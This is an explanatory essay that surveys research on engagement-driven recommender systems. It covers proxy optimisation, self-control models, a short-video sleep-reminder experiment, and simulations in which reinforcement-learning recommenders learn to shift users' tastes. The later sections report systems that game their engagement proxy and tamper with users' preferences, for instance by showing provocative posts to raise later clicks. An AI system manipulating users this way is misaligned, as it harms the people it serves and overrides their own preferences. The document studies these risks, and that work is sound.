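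Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, as a chronological feed might. (The starting numbers are invented.) Total utility is 16. The recommender shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the two attributes in its objective. This helps at first because they were scarce, and utility peaks at 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy has risen only from 2 to 10, so the recommender keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The proxy is then at its maximum of 14.1. Total utility is also 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

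The main theorem gives two conditions under which this must happen. First, pushing any attribute to an extreme must eventually become either impossible or not worth the loss in other attributes, which diminishing returns are usually enough to ensure. Second, at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. Fully optimising any fixed proxy that omits even one attribute then drives utility below any given level. Formally, the first condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, which roughly means that it doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Conversely, if this condition fails, the machine can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

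The theorem holds even if the proxy contains no mistake and the users have no weakness. In the example, everything the recommender measures is good. However, the theorem describes where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there, and a real recommender may stop well short. It also assumes that the objective stays fixed, whereas YouTube and Facebook have changed theirs several times.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising the objective can leave the person better off after each small step, provided the machine doesn't waste resources and the proxy always covers the attributes that matter most to the person at that moment. The designer has to update the proxy before the world has changed much, which may be hard if harm to a community takes years to show. A second remedy is to forbid the machine from changing the attributes that its objective leaves out, but this requires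 monitoring attributes that the designer left out because they were hard to measure.

Some recent work on more capable AI systems reaches similar conclusions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective produces disastrous outcomes, while limiting its capability by the right amount produces good ones. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't find in advance the point where further optimisation starts to make outcomes worse. A recommender company is better placed because it can change the ranking slightly, survey its users and reverse the change. This only protects users from effects that they notice and that appear while the company is still surveying them.

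### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

To repair a proxy, engineers need to know why it diverged from the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four causes. Their examples involve subjects such as wind speeds and school tests, but all four causes also occur in recommenders.

In the **regressional** case, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. The model probably overrated the video with the highest predicted rating, so viewers will like it less than predicted. This is the bell-curve case above, and it affects every imperfect proxy. It usually does little harm, because the top video is still the best bet.

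In the **extremal** kind, the score reaches a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among visits of five to thirty minutes, a longer visit may well mean a happier viewer. A recommender that learned this could then push for five-hour sessions, where more time may mean that the viewer has lost control of their viewing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the extremal and regressional kinds to the difference between extrapolation and interpolation. A designer can correct for ordinary noise by discounting high scores, but a sudden change outside the range of past data is harder to anticipate.

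In the causal case, the company's own action raises the measure without raising the goal. People who watch four videos in a row have often enjoyed the first three. If the company makes the next video start automatically, more people will watch four in a row, but the number will be a weaker sign of enjoyment, partly because viewers no longer have to press a button to continue.

In the **adversarial** case, somebody else with different aims exploits the measure. Examples are the Polish party that turned negative after Facebook began rewarding comments and the accounts on X that beg for replies.

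*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated the adversarial kind. One language model ranked documents in answer to queries, a simple statistical model identified the features the winners shared, and a second language model rewrote some of the losing documents to have more of those features. The simulation ran for 20 rounds in six domains, including shopping, news and web search, and a third language model judged quality. In every domain, resemblance to the winners became a weaker sign of quality. For web search, the correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.10. When the rewriter targeted randomly chosen features instead, the correlation fell much less or not at all, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the result.

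The quality of the documents did not steadily fall, and in the shopping domain it rose. The ranking became weaker evidence of quality without the content getting worse, which fits the milder versions of Goodhart's law. But the researchers had told the rewriting model to preserve facts and invent nothing, and people who write for a feed have no such instructions.

### Can a platform have both?

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that repeatedly shows a user two items, and the user picks one or leaves. Everybody moderately likes the popular items, while a few users love the niche items and the rest mildly dislike them. When the users who love niche items are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by always showing everyone two popular items, so it never learns who would have loved the niche ones.

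The alternative policy first shows one niche item and one popular item. If a user's choices make it less likely than before that they love niche items, the platform switches to two popular items. Otherwise it keeps offering both types. For a platform that gives substantial weight to the future (a discount factor of 0.99 per visit), this policy lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises users' utility by 53.4 per cent. For a platform that gives weight only to the current visit, it lowers engagement by 10.6 per cent and raises users' utility by 29.3 per cent.

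The trade is so favourable because engagement counts every choice equally, however much the user values it. In a case where one user in a hundred loves niche items and a popular item has a value of 1, someone offered two popular items picks one of them 84 per cent of the time. Showing niche items to a user who loves them can therefore raise engagement only from 84 to 100 per cent, but it raises the value of each visit to that user from about 1.9 to 99. Finding out who these users are takes few recommendations, because nine out of ten of the other users ignore the niche item the first time they see it, and the platform then stops showing it to them.

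These figures depend on there being only two types of item and a small minority of users who get enormous value from one of them. The theorems also assume that the platform knows how tastes are distributed. In simulations that relax this second assumption, a similar policy still produces large gains in utility for small losses of engagement when niche lovers are rare.

A more important assumption is that users always choose what is best for them. Engagement in this model is therefore a coarse but not misleading signal, and the harm is that users never see some good items. If a few people could not resist the niche item and later regretted it, the platform would observe the same choices, and its policy would quickly find those people and keep offering them the item. Besbes and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences, in which people's choices conflict with one another, to future work.

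*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, models better matching and higher engagement as going together. A more accurate recommender steers people away from a popular default towards the title that suits them best, and more of them watch something. But the model gives any recommended title a bonus in the viewer's decision. Its proof that engagement strictly rises relies on people whose best title is worth slightly less to them than doing something else, and who watch it because Netflix recommended it. They may gain from watching if the recommendation adds real value, for instance by saving them a search, but if it only makes the title more tempting, they would have been better off doing something else.

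## How self-control problems separate use from benefit

Besbes and colleagues' model assumes that people always choose what is best for them. Kleinberg and colleagues drop that assumption, so people in their model sometimes keep watching past the point where they would rather have stopped.

### Two selves and four numbers

In the model, a user views a stream of items, such as videos. An impulsive self and a reflective self share control over whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call them system 1 and system 2, after the psychologists' terms for quick and deliberate thinking. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides, taking into account any time the impulsive self is likely to waste later. The reflective self also decides whether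 to open the app.

Four numbers describe the situation:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self and so pulls the user on to one more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another. It determines how long interest lasts.
- v is the average value of an item while that interest lasts.
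- W is the value of whatever the user could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.

A session begins with a phase in which the reflective self wants to be on the platform. The user views one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The average number of items viewed is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each item adds v and subtracts W, so this phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

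Once interest runs out, the user would like to leave but can do so only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The user therefore views one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) on average. These items bring nothing and still cost W each. Putting the two phases together gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

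expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Welfare here means the value that the user's reflective self places on using the platform, minus the value of what the user gave up to use it. If this would be negative, the user stays away, and both use and welfare are zero.

Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8. The user then wants five items per session on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the pull of "one more item" grows.

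| p | Items wanted | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 5 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

When p is 0.8, the user regrets four of the nine items but still gains from the visit. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) makes the same point about real social media: people can use a product more than they would like and still get substantial value from it.

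### Why the heaviest users may quit

If a platform can change only p, session length grows with p as long as the user keeps coming back. Engagement is therefore highest at the strongest pull the user will tolerate, where a visit has no net value to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this as Proposition 3.1. The maximum is at p = 1 − W/((v − W)/(1 − q) + W), or 5/6 with the numbers above. At that setting, the user watches twice as much as they wanted to and is no better off than if the app did not exist.

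Engineers who raised p in small steps would see sessions lengthen from five items to ten, and then the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and remark that people who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often among its heaviest users. In the model, such people leave because the app has become slightly harder to put down, and avoiding it altogether is now the only way to avoid wasting time on it. Their opinion of the content hasn't changed.

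The suddenness comes partly from the simplifying assumption that the reflective self's interest is either fully present or gone. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version in which every item is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Suppose the first item is worth 2, the value falls by 10 per cent with each later item, and W is still 1. With no pull, the user watches seven items and gains 3.4. With p at 0.8, the reflective self is willing to start only four items, but the average session lengthens to eight and welfare falls to 2.6. With p at 0.9, it is willing to start only one, the average session is ten items, and welfare is 0.5. If p rises slightly further, the user quits. Before that point, engagement also dips each time the user decides to try to leave one item sooner, which gives some warning that the user may quit.

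### What session lengths cannot show

Suppose a company changes its ranking and average sessions grow from five items to nine. That increase doesn't show whether users are better off. If the new ranking raised p from 0 to 0.8, welfare fell from 5 to 1. If it instead showed content that holds people's interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 8/9 while p stayed at 0, welfare rose from 5 to 9.

More detailed data on session lengths may not help, because p and q affect length in the same way. For example, a documentary service might have p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, and a gossip service p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, with v = 4 on both. The two services would have the same distribution of session lengths, with an average of six items, but a visit to the documentary service would be worth 14 and a visit to the gossip service 2.

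A company could distinguish the two services by surveying users after each session. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that welfare rises with session length, at least among long sessions, when q is larger than p, and eventually falls when p is larger. On the documentary service, a ten-item session is worth about 24 to the user. On the gossip service, sessions of three or four items are the most valuable, and a ten-item session is worth only 0.3. The company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the model, the gap between intended and actual use is p/(1 − p), so the company could calculate p from it. In Ahmed and colleagues' study of phone use, the same gap predicted regret better than session length did.

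### When a stronger pull helps

The lowest possible p isn't always best, because a platform chooses features such as topic, length or style rather than p itself. Each kind of content has its own p, q and v, which the platform can't see. Making a history video funnier may make it both harder to stop watching and more worth watching.

Kleinberg and colleagues' third example covers this case by letting v rise with p. If v is 2 + 0.8p and the other numbers stay the same, welfare rises from 5 when p is 0 to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5. It then falls to 4.2 when p is 0.8 and to zero when p is about 0.9, where sessions are longest. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only up to the peak. Eliminating unwanted viewing would also be a mistake, because at the peak the user still views one unwanted item per session.

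Whether engagement misleads a platform therefore depends on the range of content available to it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best available content only if it has either a higher p or both a higher q and a lower v. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The series wastes people's time even if they have perfect self-control.

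A companion theorem bounds the loss to users when no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose p never exceeds 0.1, v is always within 0.1 of 2, and the best content for users would produce sessions of five items. Maximising engagement then costs users at most 1.23 per session, out of a possible 5 or so. Such content is like the salad in Kleinberg and colleagues' party example. The theorem offers little reassurance about a general video service, because its catalogue also includes content like the potato chips.

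### A platform that means well

The platform in these examples need not be greedy. Suppose a charity runs the app, cares only about its users' welfare and treats longer sessions as a sign of it, which would be reasonable if p were zero. It tests changes, keeps the ones that lengthen sessions, and may end up at p = 5/6, where its users gain nothing. A well-meaning outsider would have the same difficulty. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed for the user but can observe only the user's activity.

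*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about a smart pantry that learns what to stock from its owner's behaviour. The paper assumes that the maker sells the pantry like any other appliance and so has no motive to encourage snacking. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to any algorithm that learns preferences from behaviour affected by psychological biases.

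The argument shows that good intentions are not enough, but not that incentives don't matter. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the pursuit of profit may be a large part of the problem. The charity and an advertising company would make the same choice only as long as the charity believed that session length measured welfare. Once a survey showed otherwise, the charity would lower p, while the company would lose revenue by doing so. YouTube has surveyed its viewers for years, and Facebook's staff told the company what its ranking formula was promoting. Innocent error probably explains why these companies started optimising engagement better than it explains why they still do.

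### Is the reflective self right?

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's true ones. This approach is common in behavioural economics, but *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects that it pictures a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person by ordinary psychology.

Their example is Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his attention, information, intelligence or self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. He may still find that reason doesn't settle which matters more, and if so he makes no mistake by taking whichever is at the front. Joe would then have no hidden true preference that the cafeteria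 could discover.

Somebody who planned to watch five videos but watched nine may be like Joe. Perhaps the plan was too strict, and watching nine was fine. The objection is weaker for people who repeatedly try to stop and fail. Infante and colleagues accept that a two-self model may be reasonable for drug users in that position, though they doubt its use for everyday inconsistencies. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea of correcting errors in people's preferences. It relies on structural rationality (roughly, consistency among a person's attitudes) and argues that this standard doesn't require an inner rational agent.

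Some designers avoid the question of hidden preferences by asking people to form explicit ones. *Compass* (2026) describes a tool that prompts users to write down what they want from a feed while scrolling, lets them refine it, and adjusts the recommendations to match. Kleinberg and colleagues' model is still partly useful if Infante and colleagues are right, because someone who rejects its welfare formula as a measure of how well off people are could still use it to predict when they will quit.

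### Do people see it coming?

In the model, users know how much a visit is worth to them on average and stay away if that value is negative, which protects them from being worse off on average than they would be without the app. Users who underestimate the pull lose that protection. If p is 0.9 but a user thinks it is 0.8, the user expects to gain 1 from each visit but loses 4 on average.

*Digital Addiction* (2021), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, reports the experiment behind the 2026 brief. About 2,000 American adults predicted how much they would use social media, web browsers and YouTube on their phones. The control group underestimated its use by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 per cent, even after being reminded of its recent use. On average, then, people predict their own behaviour fairly well, although it is easier to predict how much time they will spend than whether it will be worth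 it.

Participants didn't always act on what they foresaw. Some learned three weeks in advance that they would be paid to cut down their use. They correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments stopped, which means they knew that use is habit-forming. If they had acted on that knowledge, they would have started cutting down before the payments began, to make the paid weeks easier. Their early reduction was only 12 per cent as large as the researchers' model implied, and may have been zero.

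### Items that affect one another

Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that each item comes from the same pool, whatever the user has already seen, but habits conflict with this assumption. Participants in the experiment cut their use by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. Their use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks afterwards, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. If viewing today makes the apps harder to resist tomorrow, the model understates the harm from a high p. Interest can also fall during a session, making later items less valuable than earlier ones, as in the model in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022).

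Many feeds also adapt to the user during a session, which gives the user some influence. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* studies this by building on Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Its example is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The reflective self can refuse a song, but once it accepts one, the impulsive self determines how long the listening lasts. If the singer's songs lead to ten minutes of listening on average and calm music leads to four, the person must accept the singer less than 40 per cent of the time for the algorithm to get more engagement from calm music.

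When people refuse a song, they give up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Only people who give enough weight to the future find this worthwhile, and the rest end up with whatever the algorithm favours. The paper shows that a button for signalling disinterest can greatly reduce the foresight people need, even if pressing it takes a little effort and brings no other benefit.

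### Autoplay and breaks

Autoplay raises p without changing the content, because the next video starts before the reflective self can decide. The model implies that this matters most for content that already has a strong pull. If a company introduced autoplay and viewing of celebrity gossip rose far more than viewing of science videos, the company could infer that the gossip was more moreish and rely less on engagement when ranking it.

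*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested autoplay on 76 American subscribers, half of whom turned it off for 10 to 17 days. Both groups watched more than they had in the previous six months, perhaps because they knew researchers were studying them. But the increase was 21 minutes a day smaller without autoplay, and sessions were about 17 minutes shorter. The gap between episodes grew by only 24 seconds. The time between sessions did not clearly change.

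The model would predict these results if a short pause lets the reflective self take over, but they would also make sense if having to press a button deters even people who want another episode. The study didn't measure whether participants were better off, and participants disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having. Before the experiment, 95 per cent had said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, so many of them were either content with the extra viewing or unaware of what was causing it.

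A reminder to take a break has the opposite effect to autoplay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat it as an item with little pull and little value, which leaves the user's wish for content unsatisfied. They also prove that a feed mixing several kinds of item behaves as if it had the weighted average of their p, q and v. Suppose a break replaces one item in ten, with p and v at 0 and q at 1. For the user in the earlier table with p = 0.8, sessions shorten from 9 items to 8.1, and welfare rises from 1 to 1.9. For a user who feels no pull, the breaks only interrupt, and welfare falls from 5 to 4.4. This is a reason to let people choose whether to have breaks. If a growing number of people asked for them, that would also suggest that the feed was becoming more compulsive.

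### How many choices to offer

Some services show a set of options instead of a single stream. More options make it more likely that one is excellent, but also that one catches the impulsive self's eye first. If each thumbnail has a 10 per cent chance of catching its eye, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five thumbnails and 65 per cent with ten. In Kleinberg and colleagues' calculations, the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for users.

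The reverse can also happen. In one of their examples, W is 1, each thumbnail has a 1 per cent chance of tempting the user, and the user wants exactly one item, which may be worth 1.011 or 1.05. With one option, the expected loss from being drawn into further viewing is about 0.010, so even the poorer item is just worth watching. With two options, the expected loss rises to about 0.020, and the user holds out for the better item or leaves. The user watches less with two options but is better off, while a platform maximising engagement would offer one.

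In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) study which items to offer users. They give each item an enrichment value, which is the user's real benefit from it, and a temptation value. Users choose the item with the highest weighted average of the two. With equal weights, a documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 2 scores 5, and a gossip video with enrichment 3 and temptation 9 scores 6. A user offered both watches the gossip video and gets 5 fewer units of enrichment, so the platform should show only the documentary.

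That advice changes if the user has a tempting alternative elsewhere. Suppose another app offers enrichment of 1 and temptation of 10, for a score of 5.5. A user who sees only the documentary will leave for it and get enrichment of 1, whereas the gossip video would have kept them and given them 3. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a recommender serving its users' interests has to estimate what they would otherwise be doing. For a student putting off exam revision, the best recommendation may be something dull, or nothing at all.

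## How a learning system finds weaknesses nobody pointed out

The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model can't observe how strongly an item pulls users to keep going, but it can still end up serving the items with the strongest pull. A real recommender can reach the same result through retraining, because it learns from logs of how people responded to its earlier recommendations. Those recommendations affect how people behave, which then affects what it recommends next.

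Suppose that tired people find it hard to stop after a clip that ends on a cliffhanger. Nobody at the company knows this, and the model has no variable for tiredness. But it does have the time of day, and after 1 a.m. cliffhangers bring in 10 per cent more logged watch time per showing than other clips. If each round of retraining gives each kind of clip a share of the late-night feed in proportion to the watch time it brought in in the previous round, the ratio of cliffhangers to other clips grows by 10 per cent per round. Starting from half the feed, cliffhangers fill 72 per cent of it after ten rounds and 87 per cent after twenty.

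Real systems rank clips instead of dividing up the feed like this, but a small advantage can build up in the same way. The system now exploits a human weakness, though no engineer had to intend this and the system stores only numbers linking the hour, the clip and the expected watch time. The arithmetic would be the same if people were glad to have watched the favoured clips, so the loop does harm only where people's behaviour is a poor guide to their welfare.

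The log covers only what the system showed, so the system is also slow to correct some mistakes, such as wrongly guessing that someone dislikes a kind of video. A Chinese video company seems to have corrected such a mistake by accident while trying to get its users to go to bed.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the company raised the ranking score of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 per cent of its users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. A typical user's feed contains about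 400 videos a day, so the company changed very little of what anyone saw.

The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75 per cent more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 per cent more overall than the control group. These averages cover everyone in the treatment group, though only 18 per cent of them received a reminder. So did 2 per cent of the control group, because a few reminders appeared in their feeds without a boost. Luo and colleagues estimate that, for people who saw a reminder because of the boost, late-night use rose by 93 per cent and overall use by 13.5 per cent.

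The effect outlasted the campaign. Overall use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks, after which the researchers could no longer distinguish the increase from zero. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week, the last week they report.

A half-minute clip can't account for this directly. Luo and colleagues attribute it to forced exploration: the boost made the system recommend something it would not otherwise have recommended. On their account, the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrity entertainment and showed them too little of it to correct the estimate. These people responded to the celebrities in the boosted clips, and the next update of the model took account of their responses. The system kept what it had learned after the company stopped boosting the clips.

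Changes in the feed fit this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up 3.9 per cent more of the treatment group's recommendations than of the control group's, and anime 2.5 per cent more, while books took up 2.4 per cent less. The categories that gained were generally those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in celebrity fans' feeds. People became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind. If the clips had merely advertised celebrity content, the increase should have been especially large for related videos.

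Some of the evidence is weaker. If this account is right, people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content should have changed most, because the system had most to learn about them. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6 per cent after the campaign, much less than the share of games. Part of the shift may reflect the later hours, if people prefer games to books at 2 a.m. Luo and colleagues also can't fully rule out that the friendly clips made people like the app more, though live-stream viewing, which a different system handles, did not increase. The company could have tested the explanation more directly by resetting the learned profiles of a random half of the treatment group after the campaign. If late-night use had then fallen back only in that half, the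 recommender would have been responsible.

### Did the viewers gain or lose?

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to better matching, arguing that the campaign corrected the system's misjudgments of what some people liked. They suggest that companies could run similar campaigns to discover hidden tastes, but acknowledge that this conflicts with the aim of the original campaign. They leave open how users' welfare was affected.

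The available data can't show why people watched more. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the recommendations may have held their interest for longer or been harder to stop watching. Either change could also make people more likely to watch whatever came next.

The timing gives some reason to suspect a loss, because the rise was concentrated in the hours when the company itself was advising people to sleep. By the last two weeks, late-night use was still higher but total use was not clearly higher, so some viewing may have moved from day to night. But some of these viewers may have been night-shift workers who had nothing better to do at 3 a.m.

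A short survey of when people had meant to stop watching would have helped. If the treatment group watched further past their intended stopping times than the control group did, that would point to a loss of control. If they had planned to stay up later but overran by no more than the control group, that would suggest they had found something they wanted to stay up for. The company could also have offered some of the treatment group their old recommendations back during the day and counted how many accepted. Sleep data from phones or watches would show what the extra viewing had replaced.

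### Systems that plan ahead

On Luo and colleagues' account, the recommender found tastes that people already had. A more worrying possibility is that a system could learn to change people's tastes. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time, creates an incentive for this. In a recommender, an action is a recommendation and the reward is usually engagement. The system tries to maximise

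r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the current recommendation, r₁ the reward from the next, and so on. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is zero, the system is short-sighted and cares only about the next click. If γ is close to one, it can pay to give up clicks now in order to turn the user into someone who will click more later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated this with political posts. One simulated user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. Each right-wing post provokes this user and makes later clicks on left-wing posts more likely, up to a limit of 75 per cent. The system makes 30 recommendations. If it recommended only left-wing posts, it would get 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing posts were enough to push the user to the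 limit (eight is an invented figure), the system could show those first and get an average of 0.8 clicks from them and 16.5 from the remaining 22 left-wing posts, or 17.3 in total. A system that maximised only immediate clicks would never do this, because each right-wing post is less likely to be clicked than a left-wing one.

The simulated recommender learned such a strategy without being told to polarise anyone. With left-leaning users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring what they liked, then showed them mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mostly left-wing posts in the second half. With right-leaning users, it showed mostly left-wing posts first and mostly right-wing posts afterwards. With centrists, whose tastes it could not usefully change, it mostly recommended what they already liked.

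Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They define a system as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect users' tastes. A system can meet this definition without having any concept of manipulation. The definition is hard to apply to a real service because nobody can train a second recommender on people it doesn't influence.

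A crude alternative collected nearly as much total reward in the simulation. It recommended the first ten posts at random, then kept to whichever source had earned the most clicks. But repeated training of the learning system kept producing tampering. A company in that position could give up tampering and lose little, provided it knew about the tampering.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to discourage such behaviour with a penalty in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their simulated users have tastes that sit on a circle and drift towards whatever seems likely to be rewarding. Users in some regions choose more predictably and so are easier to satisfy. The researchers scored each recommender by how well its items suited users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

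| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Long-horizon | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by moving its users to one region of the circle, where it gave them things their earlier selves would not have wanted. The short-sighted system moved them in the same direction, but less far. The third system had to do well on engagement and on two measures of what Carroll and colleagues call "safe shifts", meaning changes in taste that they trust not to be very harmful. They describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight. It was 30 per cent compared with the long-horizon system and 8 per cent compared with the short-sighted one.

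To apply such a penalty, a company would need to know, before releasing a new recommender, how it will change people. The researchers trained a model to predict this from records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, without access to their tastes. A recommender trained with that model still did much better on the three scores combined than one trained without a penalty. However, the researchers had to assume they knew roughly how people's choices follow from their tastes, and nobody can check the predicted tastes of real users against their true ones.

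### Can a short-sighted system avoid the problem?

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that rewarding a recommender only for the next click does not always prevent it from changing its audience. A recommender that aims to predict clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. It might change people's interests or drive away those whose clicks are hard to predict. A short-sighted learner normally behaves as if this second route did not exist, and the researchers call the incentive to take it hidden.

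Researchers used a simple game to test whether an incentive to raise future rewards stays hidden. In any round, a learner can give up half a point to receive a full point in the next. A learner rewarded only for the current round should never make this trade, and ordinary ones almost never did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to make the trade tended to score higher because they benefited from their earlier trades, so they were copied more often. Many learners ended up making the trade, even though each one's own training still rewarded only the current round.

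The same method had a similar effect in a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing a story increased users' interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the top story suited them. Selection improved the recommenders' accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers tried rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own changes. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

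A/B testing is a selection process of this kind. A version of a recommender that happens to make its test users more habitual or easier to predict may win for that reason. Krueger and colleagues did not test this on a real service. Their result shows only that a short-sighted objective doesn't rule out this effect.

### What deployed systems have shown

All three studies assume that recommendations change their simulated users' tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, but they simplified it heavily. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will be like that. The simulations therefore show what a learning system would do if people's tastes could be moved in these ways, but not how far real tastes move.

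Companies including YouTube and Meta use reinforcement learning in live recommenders. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) examines results from a live video service that made two changes to such a system. One corrected for earlier versions of the recommender having selected the training data, and it nearly tripled how often the system put forward videos from outside the usual top ranks. The other raised watch time by 0.85 per cent. The designers had assumed that today's recommendations affect what a person wants tomorrow, but the survey notes that they did not isolate this effect, so the gain may have come from a better choice of videos.

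The sleep-reminder experiment, by contrast, provides good evidence that a live recommender changed its behaviour after users changed theirs, but it did not measure users' tastes. The logs might have looked much the same if the campaign had given people a new liking for celebrities and games instead of uncovering an old one.

### Changes that users welcome

Even a proven change in taste is not necessarily harmful. Someone who started listening to jazz because of a recommendation may be grateful for it. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a system can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones without knowing people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, one author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that changed this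 taste would help, while one that kept suggesting meals without mushrooms would leave the dislike in place. A guilty pleasure is the opposite case, in which a person likes something but would rather not like it.

On this view, Carroll and colleagues' safe shifts rest on the wrong comparison. Random recommendations remove the system's influence, but people have no particular reason to want the tastes they would develop by watching random videos. The penalty would also discourage recommendations that lead someone to like jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless systems, but defend it as a cautious starting point.

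Another proposal has a similar weakness. A company could reward its recommender for the engagement predicted by a fixed model of each person's tastes, which would remove the incentive to change those tastes. But as Kasirzadeh and Evans point out, a user who became interested in politics for reasons of their own would keep getting recommendations suited to their old tastes.

Ashton and Franklin propose that the recommender ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users its estimate of their tastes and let them correct it. They concede that a system might respond by influencing people's meta-preferences instead, and nobody knows how easy that would be. Asking for consent also requires the company to predict the change, and Carroll and colleagues have so far shown such prediction only in simulation.

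### Creators who optimise the same proxy

Creators, like the recommender, adapt to engagement, as the political parties that changed their posts on Facebook did. Creators can also make new material that exploits a weakness more effectively than anything already in the catalogue.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game. Each creator decides how much to spend on quality, which viewers value, and how much on tricks such as sensational titles, which viewers dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks are cheaper. The platform shows the most engaging item that the viewer would not refuse, and the creator of that item earns one point. In the simplest version:

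engagement = quality + tricks

value to viewer = 1 + quality − tricks

cost to creator = quality + 0.1 × tricks

The 1 in the second line is the value of an item made with no effort. The viewer leaves if the total value falls below zero. The table compares three items under these formulas.

| Item | Quality | Tricks | Cost | Engagement | Value to viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
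| All effort on quality | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
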